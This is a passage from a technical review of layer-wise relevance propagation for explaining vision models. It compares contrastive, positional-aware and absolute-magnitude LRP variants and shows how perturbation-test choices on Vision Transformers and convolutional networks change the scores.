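$$6m_1-3m_2-3m_3=6\left(m_1-\tfrac{1}{2}m_2-\tfrac{1}{2}m_3\right),$$

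$$0.21m_1-0.14m_2-0.07m_3=0.21\left(m_1-\tfrac{2}{3}m_2-\tfrac{1}{3}m_3\right),$$

before the methods remove negative values. A contrastive start is thus a fast way of subtracting finished maps. If the maps for all classes are identical, the result is zero everywhere.

When the target map and the average map of the other classes are nearly identical, subtracting one from the other leaves small differences. Suppose three patches have relevances of 0.500, 0.300 and 0.200 in the target map, and 0.498, 0.301 and 0.201 in the average map. The differences are 0.002, −0.001 and −0.001. A heatmap scaled to its own maximum would show the first patch in full colour, although an error of 0.003 in one of the maps could change the ranking of the patches. But the differences aren't necessarily noise, because errors that both maps share cancel out.

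Gu and colleagues found that the remaining difference separated zebras from elephants on VGG16. But Sixt and colleagues concluded that CLRP leaves the underlying problem unsolved. In one example, they scaled z⁺-rule maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" to between 0 and 1 and subtracted them. The difference had an L1 norm, a measure of its total absolute size, of only 0.000371.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP are linear in the same way, so either could use a contrastive start. Transformer Attribution could not, because its normalisation rescales each branch in proportion to the total relevance being divided. If that total is zero, every relevance becomes zero at the first skip connection. A contrastive version would have to subtract one finished map from another.

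The original starting values cause another problem with the ε-rule, because logits can be negative. Suppose a rival class has a logit of −2 and one input contributes −3 to it. That input lowers the rival's logit, so it should count in favour of the target. But if the rival starts with a relevance of −1, the input receives (−3)/(−2) × (−1) = −1.5 under the ε-rule, which counts against the target. The inputs' shares of relevance can also become very large if the rival's logit is close to zero. The z⁺-rule avoids both problems because it ignores negative contributions.

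With signed rules, it is safer to compute an ordinary LRP map for each class, starting from that class's own logit, and then subtract one map from the other. In this example, the rival's map starts from −2. Subtracting it is the same as starting from +2, so the input correctly receives (−3)/(−2) × 2 = 3. A map for "dog" minus a map for "wolf" explains the difference between the two logits, and it sums to that difference if the rules conserve relevance.

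### Tests of CLRP and SGLRP on convolutional networks

Gu and colleagues measured the effect of hiding one small patch. On each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they replaced the 9 × 9 pixels around the most relevant point with average values from the dataset and recorded how far the output for the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.077 | 0.081 |
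| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The drop was 29% larger with CLRP1 than with LRP on AlexNet, but only 4% larger on VGG16. Guided Backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients at each ReLU, did best on VGG16. Yet Sixt and colleagues found that its maps stay the same when the last layer's weights are randomized, so they can't be specific to a class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, a 2025 theoretical paper, tries to explain how such maps can be reliable in occlusion tests and still be insensitive to random weights. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method can score well by finding that object without distinguishing between classes.

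Gu and colleagues also checked how much of the strongest relevance fell inside the box around the target object. Both versions of CLRP consistently did better than LRP, although this test measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG16 with patches from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 pixels. At every size, hiding the patches chosen with SGLRP lowered the probability of the correct class more than hiding those chosen with LRP or CLRP. They then ran the test for the second most probable class, which often corresponds to a different object in the picture, and SGLRP again did best. Hiding the point with the highest LRP relevance raised the probability of this class, probably because that point lay on the main object. The second test is stronger evidence for contrast than the first, because a method can't succeed in it simply by finding the most prominent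 object.

SGLRP did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert. Iwana and colleagues thought the other classes overwhelmed the target in such cases.

### Explaining the probability

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), generalised the idea to other methods that work backwards from the output. If $\phi^k$ is the ordinary map for the logit of class $k$, their weighted contrast is

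$$\phi^t_{\mathrm{weighted}}=\phi^t-\sum_{s\ne t}\alpha_s\phi^s,\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\ne t}e^{y_k}},$$

where $y_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The weights $\alpha_s$ are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to sum to 1. In the three-class example they are 2/3 and 1/3, as in SGLRP, but Wang and Wang apply them to maps that start from the logits.

Logits of 6, 4.75 and 4.05 give the probabilities in that example. Weighted contrast with LRP would start from (6, −3.17, −1.35). These values sum to 1.48, the difference between the target's logit and the weighted average of the other logits. CLRP and SGLRP always start from a total of zero, so their maps don't show the size of this difference.

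Wang and Wang proved that, for gradient methods, weighted contrast is the same as explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit, apart from a scale factor, so it needs only one backward pass instead of one per class. They extended the argument to other linear rules, including LRP, but their experiments used plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies activations by gradients, all on convolutional networks.

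In one experiment, they explained the two most probable classes for photographs of birds, using only images where the second class had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions with positive values for a class and blurred the rest, or did the reverse, and recorded that class's share of the two classes' combined probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment. The results with Grad-CAM were:

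| Class (share on intact image) | Regions kept | Ordinary, original | Contrastive, original | Ordinary, repeat | Contrastive, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable (0.71) | Positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most probable (0.71) | Negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second (0.29) | Positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second (0.29) | Negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

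The ordinary maps were nearly useless for the second class. In the original experiment, keeping the regions they marked as supporting it gave a share of 0.406, and keeping the regions they marked as opposing it gave 0.418. With contrastive maps, the two shares were 0.776 and 0.137.

The benefit was much smaller when one class dominated. On images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, Eriksson and colleagues found that keeping positive regions gave 0.981 with ordinary maps and 0.979 with contrastive maps. Keeping negative regions gave 0.442 with ordinary maps and 0.351 with contrastive maps. They suggest that the maps of many unlikely classes largely cancel when added together, so little is left to subtract.

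### What happens on Vision Transformers

Eriksson and colleagues also tried the contrastive method on ViT-B/16, after fine-tuning it on photographs of food. They used Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention rollout, but not LRP. With both methods, they explained the probability instead of the logit and removed the steps that discard negative values.

Most of the Grad-CAM maps bore no visible relation to the image. Eriksson and colleagues suspected this was because a ViT mixes information between patches. Rollout worked better. In a picture with pad thai and fried rice, the ordinary maps already highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and contrast made the maps more detailed. In a picture with sushi and ramen, one class dominated and contrast changed little. The researchers judged these maps by eye and reported no perturbation scores for the ViT, so the experiment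 shows only that the method can run on a ViT and sometimes produces plausible maps.

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, measured class-specificity directly but didn't test CLRP or SGLRP. They used ViT-S/8, a small ViT with 8 × 8 pixel patches, and 1,000 ImageNet images that each contained several objects. They blurred pixels in both removal orders and computed the perturbation gap for one object's logit. They then repeated this with the map for a different object in the same image, still recording the first object's logit. If the maps are class-specific, the second object's map should give a much smaller gap.

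| Method | Gap with the right map | Reduction with the wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| Last-block attention | 393 | 0 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 3 |
| Gradient-only successor to Transformer Attribution | 643 | 293 |
| Gradient × Input | 439 | 433 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 681 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 |

CDAM, the paper's own method, applies Gradient × Input to the tokens entering the last block. If the reduction is larger than the original gap, the wrong map's gap was negative, so its ranking was partly reversed for the recorded class.

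Using the wrong map reduced partial LRP's gap by less than 1%, so the method found regions that mattered to the network but didn't distinguish which object they belonged to. CDAM also stops at the last block, but its maps were highly class-specific, so stopping early doesn't by itself explain why partial LRP fails this test.

Gradient × Input lost almost all of its gap, which suggests that signed relevance can be class-specific on a ViT without any subtraction. CP-LRP and AttnLRP are closely related to Gradient × Input, but their best settings for ViTs use the γ-rule, and a large γ could make the maps for different classes somewhat similar again. Sixt and colleagues found that even an αβ-rule that passes on some negative relevance, with α = 2 and β = 1, still had the rank-one problem on convolutional networks. The γ values that Achtibat and colleagues chose for ViTs are small, but their effect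 on class-specificity has not been measured.

### Testing a contrastive map on a contrastive output

Most perturbation tests of LRP on ViTs record the target's logit, which can make a good contrastive map look bad. Suppose a network gives "dog" a logit of 8 and "wolf" a logit of 6. The fur contributes 3 to both. A collar contributes 1.5 to "dog" and −1 to "wolf". If the contributions simply add up, hiding each region has these effects:

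| Hidden region | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Difference | Probability of "dog" between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Fur | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Collar | 6.5 | 7 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

An ordinary map for "dog" gives the fur a relevance of 3 and the collar 1.5, while a contrastive map gives them 0 and 2.5. If the test records the dog logit, the ordinary map scores better, because hiding the fur lowers that logit by 3. But of the two, only hiding the collar reverses the choice between the classes. A test of the contrastive map should therefore record the difference between the logits or the probability of "dog".

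Wang and Wang saw the same mismatch on nine convolutional networks. They changed pixels slightly in the direction each kind of gradient map indicated. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy the most. These two measures moved together, but changes in the logit did not match them. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed this pattern.

The logit difference is the natural choice for "why dog rather than wolf?", since a third class can't affect it. Probability suits "why dog rather than anything else?", but it barely changes when the network is very confident. With two classes, a fall in the logit difference from 10 to 7 lowers the target's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9991, although the target has lost 30% of its lead.

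Eriksson and colleagues point out that a map computed from the probability should do better than a logit map when the test records probability. Ordinary LRP has the same advantage in tests that record the logit. A fair comparison on a ViT would score both kinds of map on both outputs and include images with several objects, where explaining the wrong class should lower the score.

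## What do positional and absolute-magnitude rules add?

Contrastive LRP changes where the backward pass starts, while two other methods change how relevance is assigned during the pass. Positional-aware LRP (PA-LRP) gives relevance to a patch's position as well as its content. The absolute-magnitude rule (absLRP) lets a neuron pass on more relevance when large positive and negative contributions to it nearly cancel. Both methods did well in their inventors' tests on ViTs. However, the PA-LRP test hides only patch content, and absLRP's lead comes mainly from a metric its inventors designed.

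### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so a ViT adds a position vector to each one. The first block receives $z_i=E_i+P_i$, where $E_i$ is a patch's content vector and $P_i$ is its position vector. The position vectors are learned in training and are the same for every image. When LRP reaches this sum, only the relevance of $E_i$ continues to the pixels. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) object that earlier methods drop the relevance of $P_i$.

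PA-LRP redefines the input as a set of pairs, each with a content part and a position part:

$$\mathcal S=\{(E_i,(P_{i,1},\dots,P_{i,K}))\;:\;i=1,\dots,L\}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $K$ the number of layers. A model that adds positions only at the input needs one position part per token. For learned position vectors, PA-LRP applies the ε-rule to the addition, separately for each number in the vector:

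$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}\,R(z_i).$$

If the content is 3, the position 1 and the relevance of their sum 2, the content receives 1.5 and the position 0.5.

Many newer models use rotary encodings instead. In every attention layer, they rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. If $\Theta_{i,k}$ is the rotation matrix for token $i$ in layer $k$, and $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ are the rotated query and key, PA-LRP assigns

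$$R(\Theta_{i,k})=\tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i)+\tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i).$$

This is AttnLRP's even split, applied to the product of the rotation matrix and the query or key. It wouldn't work with CP-LRP, which gives queries and keys no relevance to split.

The last step adds up the positive relevances of each token's content and positions:

$$R_i=\sum_d R(E_i)_d^{+}+\sum_{k}\sum_{d} R(P_{i,k})_d^{+}.$$

### Conservation depends on what counts as input

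With learned encodings, the relevance of $z_i$ equals the relevance of $E_i$ plus that of $P_i$, so a map that leaves out $P_i$ violates conservation because it doesn't sum to the logit. Bakish and colleagues found that the positional encodings' share of the total relevance was 16.75% in DeiT-Tiny, 22.39% in DeiT-Small and 9.22% in DeiT-Base.

However, a vector that is the same for every image is mathematically a bias. The AttnLRP paper counts relevance absorbed by biases as preserved, so by that accounting no relevance is missing here either.

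Rotary encodings are different because a rotation is a linear step with fixed weights. Earlier rules pass all the relevance through it to the unrotated query and key, which conserves the total but attributes all of it to content. PA-LRP assigns half to the rotation matrix and collects that half separately in each layer. The proof that content and position relevance add up to the output assumes that the other LRP rules conserve relevance. With AttnLRP, the sum matches the output only if it includes the relevance absorbed by the softmax bias.

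The final sum breaks conservation in any case, because it discards negative relevance. For learned encodings, this step is also what makes the map differ from one that ordinary LRP can produce. If the signs were kept, adding $R(E_i)$ and $R(P_i)$ would give $R(z_i)$, which ordinary LRP obtains by stopping at the first block's input. Suppose the content value is 3 and the position value is −2, and their sum, 1, has a relevance of 1. The content then receives a relevance of 3 and the position −2. PA-LRP discards the −2 and counts 3, while stopping at the block's input would count 1.

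Bakish and colleagues also constructed a two-token attention layer in which earlier rules assign zero relevance to both tokens. The query, key and value weights are all zero, each value is a constant bias, and the attention scores depend only on the distance between the tokens. But the calculation leaves out the softmax, which would make each row of attention weights sum to 1. The output would then equal the constant bias wherever the tokens were. The example therefore doesn't show that earlier rules miss a positional effect in a standard attention layer.

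### Results on DeiT

The vision experiments used three sizes of DeiT, which has learned position vectors, so they didn't test the rotary rule. Bakish and colleagues followed the procedure of the 2021 Transformer Attribution test on ImageNet, so the scores are again areas under the accuracy curve. They don't state the fill value.

| Model | Method | Least-relevant-first, predicted (higher is better) | Least-relevant-first, correct | Most-relevant-first, predicted (lower is better) | Most-relevant-first, correct |
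|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | AttnLRP | 52.185 | 47.516 | 10.784 | 8.032 |
| DeiT-Base | PA-LRP | 54.970 | 50.174 | 9.918 | 9.237 |
| DeiT-Small | AttnLRP | 50.662 | 45.105 | 10.511 | 9.761 |
| DeiT-Small | PA-LRP | 53.482 | 47.948 | 9.135 | 8.477 |
| DeiT-Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.832 | 37.499 | 2.796 | 2.503 |
| DeiT-Tiny | PA-LRP | 50.126 | 42.567 | 3.579 | 3.214 |

PA-LRP did better in every least-relevant-first comparison. The average gain for the predicted class was 3.97 points, but more than half of that came from DeiT-Tiny, which gained 6.29 points, while the larger models gained about 2.8 each. PA-LRP did worse in three of the six most-relevant-first comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The perturbation gap still grew in all six, by 1.5 to 5.5 points.

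PA-LRP's gain is mainly in the test that removes the least relevant patches first, and the example maps suggest why. AttnLRP concentrates relevance on a few patches, such as a bird's beak, while PA-LRP spreads it over the whole animal. A broad map keeps more of the object visible in that test, but it doesn't necessarily give the highest relevance to the patch whose removal does the most damage.

PA-LRP also matched outlines of the objects slightly better:

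| Model | Pixel accuracy, AttnLRP | Pixel accuracy, PA-LRP | mIoU, AttnLRP | mIoU, PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 72.204 | 72.698 | 50.100 | 51.400 |
| DeiT-Small | 72.114 | 73.060 | 50.000 | 51.700 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 74.815 | 76.613 | 52.850 | 55.920 |

Better overlap with the object is weak evidence for a method that adds positions. *HiLRP* found that on datasets with large, centred objects, a fixed central blob had a higher average precision than most explanation methods. Position vectors could also bias a map towards the centre. Comparing PA-LRP with such a blob would show how much of its gain comes from this bias.

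### What hiding a patch can show about its position

Bakish and colleagues made maps from positional relevance alone but scored them only on language models, using the area under an activation curve (higher is better). On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, position-only maps scored 0.374, compared with 0.365 for AttnLRP and 0.377 for PA-LRP. On film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, the scores were 0.771 for position-only maps, 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.796 for PA-LRP.

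PA-LRP's score also depends on how it adds up relevance across layers. Without separate, positive-only sums for each layer, its score on the film reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. For language models, including positions isn't enough to improve the ranking. DeiT has only one position vector per token, so this ablation doesn't apply to it directly, but the positive-only sum could also explain part of PA-LRP's gain on DeiT. An AttnLRP map that clips negative relevance at the first block's input would be a useful control.

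For DeiT, the position-only results are example maps, which cover whole objects such as a snake or a shark. The position vectors are the same for every image, but their relevance also depends on how much a change in each vector affects the network, which varies with the image. A position-only map that outlines a shark therefore doesn't show that the network used the shark's location.

The perturbation test can't settle this question, because painting over a patch changes $E_i$ but leaves $P_i$ in place. Suppose one patch has a content relevance of 1 and a position relevance of 5, while another has 4 and 0. PA-LRP ranks the first patch higher. If these relevances are correct and the effects add up, painting over the first patch lowers the score by about 1 and painting over the second lowers it by about 4. PA-LRP would then do worse on the test even though its position relevances are correct.

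PA-LRP's better scores thus suggest that positional relevance helps locate important content. A direct test would keep the pixels and replace the position vectors with their average, in order of positional relevance. Deleting whole tokens, as Mehri and colleagues did to test SkipPLUS, removes both content and position, so it would suit PA-LRP's combined map better than painting over patches.

### The absolute-magnitude rule

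Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, changed the rule for dividing relevance within a neuron. Their rule, absLRP, is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^{+}}{\left|\sum_k x_kw_{kj}\right|+\varepsilon}\,R_j.$$

Like the z⁺-rule, the absolute-magnitude rule passes relevance only to positive contributions, but it divides by the absolute value of the neuron's output instead of the sum of the positive contributions. If two inputs contribute 2 and −1, the output is 1, so the first input's share is 2, compared with 1 under the z⁺-rule.

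The absLRP rule is meant to account for how strongly a neuron's inputs affect it. Vukadin and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which two inputs, both equal to 1, feed two hidden neurons, whose sum is the output. The first hidden neuron receives contributions of 2 and −1 from the first and second inputs, respectively, and the second receives −5 and 6, so both neurons have a value of 1. The z⁺-rule gives the two inputs equal relevance. Under absLRP they receive 2 and 6, or 25% and 75% after rescaling. If the second neuron's contributions were −17 and 18, absLRP would give the second input nine times as much relevance as the first.

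In the example, the network's output is −3 times the first input plus 5 times the second, so the first input lowers it. The ε-rule gives the inputs −3 and 5, but absLRP counts the first as supporting evidence. AbsLRP also does not conserve relevance, since an output relevance of 2 becomes 8 at the inputs. A nearly cancelling sum such as 101 − 100 passes on 101 times the relevance it received, which is similar to the problem at skip connections.

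To get class-specific maps, Vukadin and colleagues use the contrastive starting relevance from CLRP. The target class starts with a relevance of 1 and each of the others with $-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of classes. With the absolute value in the denominator, an input that raises another class's logit counts against the target even if that logit is negative, whereas the ε-rule would then count it in the target's favor.

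In a ViT, absLRP applies the same rule to linear layers, skip connections and attention. It treats the mean and variance in layer normalisation and the denominator of the softmax as constants. For each matrix product, it runs a separate backward pass for each factor and later adds the results, without the halving that AttnLRP applies.

### A metric that combines three properties

Vukadin and colleagues also object to the standard perturbation test. Besides its reliance on rankings alone, they criticise its assumption that a good explanation should identify which pixels to change in order to lower the score. In their view, an explanation should describe what matters in the image as it is. Their alternative, Global Attribution Evaluation (GAE), works as follows:

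1. Set pixels of an image to zero in ten steps, once starting with those of greatest impact and once with those of least. Input times gradient, recomputed at each step, determines the order, so the heatmap plays no part in it.
2. Compute a new heatmap at each step and measure its similarity to the original. The robustness score is high if the heatmap changes when the network's output does.
3. Build a reference map of high- and low-impact areas from the same gradients. The faithfulness score is the share of the heatmap's relevance in high-impact areas minus the share in low-impact areas.
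4. Average the robustness and faithfulness scores, and set a negative result to zero. This is the local consistency.
5. Put the image into a two-by-two mosaic with three others and explain its class. Contrastiveness is roughly the share of relevance in the correct quarter minus the share in the other three, again with a minimum of zero.
6. Multiply local consistency by contrastiveness.

The table gives the results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, along with results from ROAD, a removal test that fills hidden pixels with a weighted combination of their neighbours. HiResCAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of Grad-CAM.

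| Method | Local consistency | Contrastiveness | GAE | ROAD, most-relevant-first | ROAD, least-relevant-first | ROAD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absLRP | 0.162 | 0.564 | 0.075 | 0.457 | 0.803 | 0.346 |
| HiResCAM | 0.060 | 0.821 | 0.047 | 0.383 | 0.833 | 0.450 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.042 | 0.651 | 0.024 | 0.317 | 0.820 | 0.503 |
| LayerCAM | 0.032 | 0.745 | 0.022 | 0.399 | 0.819 | 0.420 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.018 | 0.475 | 0.006 | 0.384 | 0.813 | 0.429 |
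| Attention rollout | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.414 | 0.789 | 0.375 |
| Last-block attention | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.406 | 0.774 | 0.368 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.003 | 0.164 | 0.000 | 0.560 | 0.678 | 0.118 |

absLRP owes its first place to local consistency, since three of the other methods were more contrastive. The pattern was the same on the VOC photographs, where absLRP scored 0.164 for local consistency, 0.476 for contrastiveness and 0.072 overall, against 0.072, 0.679 and 0.045 for HiResCAM.

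Much of this lead depends on resolution. absLRP and the reference gradient map both have a value for every pixel, while the other methods enlarge a coarse grid. When Vukadin and colleagues stopped absLRP's propagation at the patches, its GAE score fell to 0.041 on ImageNet and 0.035 on VOC, below HiResCAM on both. Sending relevance only through the values, as CP-LRP does, lowered the scores less, to 0.064 and 0.047. Sending it only through the queries and keys gave 0.037 and 0.040.

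The reference map is also questionable. GAE's faithfulness score uses input times gradient as its standard, so it compares one attribution method with another, which is what Vukadin and colleagues criticise removal tests for doing. Input times gradient also did poorly on ViT-B/16 in the test by Achtibat and colleagues. Recomputing the gradients at every step probably makes the reference better than a single gradient map, but it's still uncertain.

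In the ROAD test on ImageNet, absLRP had the second-smallest gap, after Grad-CAM++. The test may disadvantage absLRP, because an isolated hidden pixel can be largely restored from its neighbours. On VOC, absLRP's gap of 0.378 ranked fifth of the eight methods.

These experiments don't show how absLRP compares with the best LRP methods for ViTs, because they include neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP. They also don't separate the effect of the new rule from that of the contrastive start. On convolutional networks, a comparison with CLRP does separate them. absLRP scored 0.272 and CLRP 0.120 on VGG16, but their scores did not differ significantly on ResNet50 (0.272 and 0.283).

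The later paper *HiLRP* also criticizes standard tests, but it judges methods partly by whether their relevances add up to the prediction, which absLRP is designed not to require. It also compares maps with Shapley values estimated over image segments. This standard is based on the network's outputs on altered images rather than on its gradients.

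## How do removal order, target class and output measure change the score?

Suppose an image has four patches, A to D. Patches A and B are redundant: the network's score for the class includes 1 point if at least one of them is visible. Patch C adds 0.4 and D does nothing, so the intact image scores 1.4. One heatmap ranks the patches ABCD, from most to least relevant, and another ranks them ACBD. Hiding one, two and then three patches gives these scores:

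| Ranking | Removal order | 1 hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | Most-relevant-first | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| ACBD | Most-relevant-first | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| ABCD | Least-relevant-first | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| ACBD | Least-relevant-first | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

ABCD wins the most-relevant-first test, where lower is better, because it removes both redundant patches first. ACBD wins the least-relevant-first test, where higher is better, because it removes the spare patch B before the useful patch C. ABCD has the larger gap, 1.6 compared with 1.4 for ACBD, but this doesn't make it the more faithful ranking. Most-relevant-first removal favors maps that find the patches needed to keep the score high, while least-relevant-first removal favors maps that find a small set of patches that is enough to do so.

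No ranking of these patches does the most damage at every step, because C is the most damaging single patch to hide but A and B are the most damaging pair. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines monotonicity as the condition that the best set of $n$ features to keep always lies inside the best set of $n+1$. The example meets this condition for keeping patches (A, then A and C, then A, B and C) but not the matching condition for hiding them. Møller et al. point out that any method that gives a single heatmap implicitly assumes monotonicity, and they consider this assumption unrealistic for many models.

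Møller and colleagues also show that the areas under the insertion and deletion curves sum to 1 if both use the same fill value. Their deletion formula hides the least relevant features first, whereas deletion usually starts with the most relevant, so this result doesn't make either removal order redundant.

### Separate curves on ViT-B/16

The two removal orders also give conflicting results on a real ViT. Achtibat and colleagues plotted separate curves for four of the methods they tested on ViT-B/16. Gradient-weighted rollout is the gradient-only successor to Transformer Attribution.

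| Method | Most-relevant-first (lower is better) | Least-relevant-first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.48 | 7.67 | 6.19 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 4.01 | 6.22 | 2.21 |
| AtMan | 5.57 | 6.27 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.63 | 3.58 | −0.05 |

AttnLRP scores best whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first, but the other three methods rank in opposite orders in the two tests. AtMan and gradient-weighted rollout nearly tie when the least relevant pixels are removed first, but rollout is 1.56 logits better when the most relevant are removed first. A study that ran only one of the tests could therefore rank AtMan second or last.

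The published gap for gradient-weighted rollout is 2.60, but the two areas differ by only 2.21, a discrepancy too large to be explained by rounding. This affects one comparison, because the gap of 2.53 for CP-LRP with the ε-rule is slightly worse than 2.60 but clearly better than 2.21.

### Accuracy, probability or logit

A logit falls whenever the class loses evidence, but accuracy changes only when another class overtakes it. In the four-patch example, suppose one rival class has a constant score. Counting correct predictions instead of adding up scores gives different gaps depending on how strong the rival is:

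| Output measured | Gap for ABCD | Gap for ACBD |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the class | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Correct predictions, rival at 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct predictions, rival at 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

ABCD scores better with the weak rival class because hiding A and B together changes the prediction. With the strong rival, losing C alone changes it, so the ranking that keeps C visible longer scores better. Averaging over thousands of images smooths out these jumps, but the result still depends on how small the network's margin between its top class and the next one usually is.

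When the network is confident, large differences in logits can become small differences in probability. If all the scores in the example are multiplied by ten and the rival's logit is set to 5, ACBD's lead of 4 logits in the least-relevant-first test shrinks to less than 0.01 in summed probability. ABCD's lead in the most-relevant-first test is still 0.72, because hiding A and B puts the target's logit below its rival's. A probability test can therefore give much more weight to one removal order than to the other, even though both count equally in the formula for the gap.

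Logits avoid this compression but have no fixed scale. Logit gaps from two networks are therefore comparable only after rescaling, for example by dividing each gap by that network's logit drop from the intact to the fully hidden image.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also criticises existing tests for counting a change of prediction to any other class, because a heatmap then gets credit even if the altered image merely confuses the network. Its metric instead measures the change towards one plausible class, and its experiments include ViT-B/16. This excludes some accidental changes, but it also narrows the question to why the network chose one class over one alternative, which suits a contrastive map better than an ordinary one.

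### Predicted or correct class

Many studies report one score for the predicted class and another for the correct class, but these terms don't always mean the same thing. In the test by Chefer and colleagues, the choice of class seems to affect only the heatmap. Partial LRP, whose heatmaps hardly depend on the class, scored the same for both, which would be unlikely if the choice had also changed which predictions counted as correct.

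Bakish and colleagues say they measure the model's score against the predicted or the target (correct) class. All their areas under the curve are lower for the correct class, in both removal orders and for both methods. This pattern suggests that the label used for scoring also changes. Agreement with the original prediction starts at 100%, while agreement with the correct label starts at the model's accuracy, so the correct-class curve begins lower. The choice of class can also change which method does better. On DeiT-Base with the most relevant regions removed first, PA-LRP beats AttnLRP for the predicted class but loses to it for the correct class.

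Misclassified images cause much of the difference. If the test measures accuracy against the correct label, such an image starts at zero and usually stays there in both orders, so it adds nothing to the gap. A gap of 40 points on correctly classified images would shrink to 32 if a fifth of all images were misclassified. Sometimes hiding the evidence for the wrong class makes the network switch to the correct one. Accuracy then rises in the most-relevant-first test, which worsens the map's score even though the map highlighted what caused the mistake.

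Using only correctly classified images avoids both problems, but the score then covers only successful predictions, and the test images differ between models. Achtibat and colleagues drew their ImageNet images at random, but they used only correct answers when testing language models on questions about a text. Misclassified images are less of a problem with logits, because the logit of the predicted class can fall whether or not the prediction was right.

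### Range, step size and sign

The two rankings in the four-patch example differ only when two patches are hidden, so a test that stopped after one patch would find no difference. Stopping early also changes which evidence most affects the score, because the least-relevant-first curve often falls only near the end and a shortened test can miss that fall.

The range also affects the size of the score. ABCD's average gap over the three partly hidden images is 1.6/3 = 0.53. Including the intact and fully hidden images, where both curves always meet, lowers it to 1.6/5 = 0.32. The area under an accuracy curve from 10% to 90% removal can reach 100 if divided by the width of the range, but only 80 if not.

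Perturbation tests can hide individual pixels or whole patches. Hiding a random 10% of an image's pixels removes about 26 of the 256 pixels in each ViT-B/16 patch. Hiding 10% of the patches removes about 20 of them and leaves the other 176 intact. A patch test also requires combining pixel relevances into one number per patch. If one patch has pixel relevances of +5 and −4 and another has +2 and +1, their sums are 1 and 3, so the second ranks higher. Ranking patches by their most relevant pixel, as in the DynamicLRP experiment, ranks the first patch higher.

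If a method assigns negative relevance, the evaluator has to choose between ranking patches by signed relevance and ranking them by absolute relevance. Suppose patch D in the four-patch example lowers the score by 0.6 instead of having no effect, and a map correctly gives it negative relevance. The signed ranking is still ABCD, but the absolute ranking is ABDC because D has a larger effect than C.

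| Ranking | Most-relevant-first sum | Least-relevant-first sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, ABCD | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Absolute, ABDC | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With the signed ranking, least-relevant-first removal hides D first and raises the score from 0.8 to 1.4. This is correct if the test is meant to show what supports the class. Ranking by absolute relevance suits a test of how much the output changes in either direction. The choice of ranking does not affect Transformer Attribution or PA-LRP, whose final maps have no negative values, but it can change the scores of CP-LRP, AttnLRP and BiCAM.

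### Four protocols side by side

The main tests of LRP on ViTs differ in most of these settings:

| Setting | Chefer and colleagues | Achtibat and colleagues | Bakish and colleagues | Su and Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | ViT-B | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-Tiny, -Small and -Base | ViT-B/16 |
| Images | 50,000 from ImageNet | 3,200 random ImageNet images | ImageNet, number not given | ImageNet, VOC and COCO |
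| Output | Top-1 accuracy | Logit | Accuracy | Not defined, probably accuracy |
| Class | Predicted and correct | Predicted | Predicted and correct | Not stated |
| Unit removed | Pixels | Pixels | Pixels | Whole patches, one at a time |
| Range averaged | 10–90% | Whole range | 10–90% | Whole range |
| Scale | Percent | Logits | Percent | 0 to 1 |

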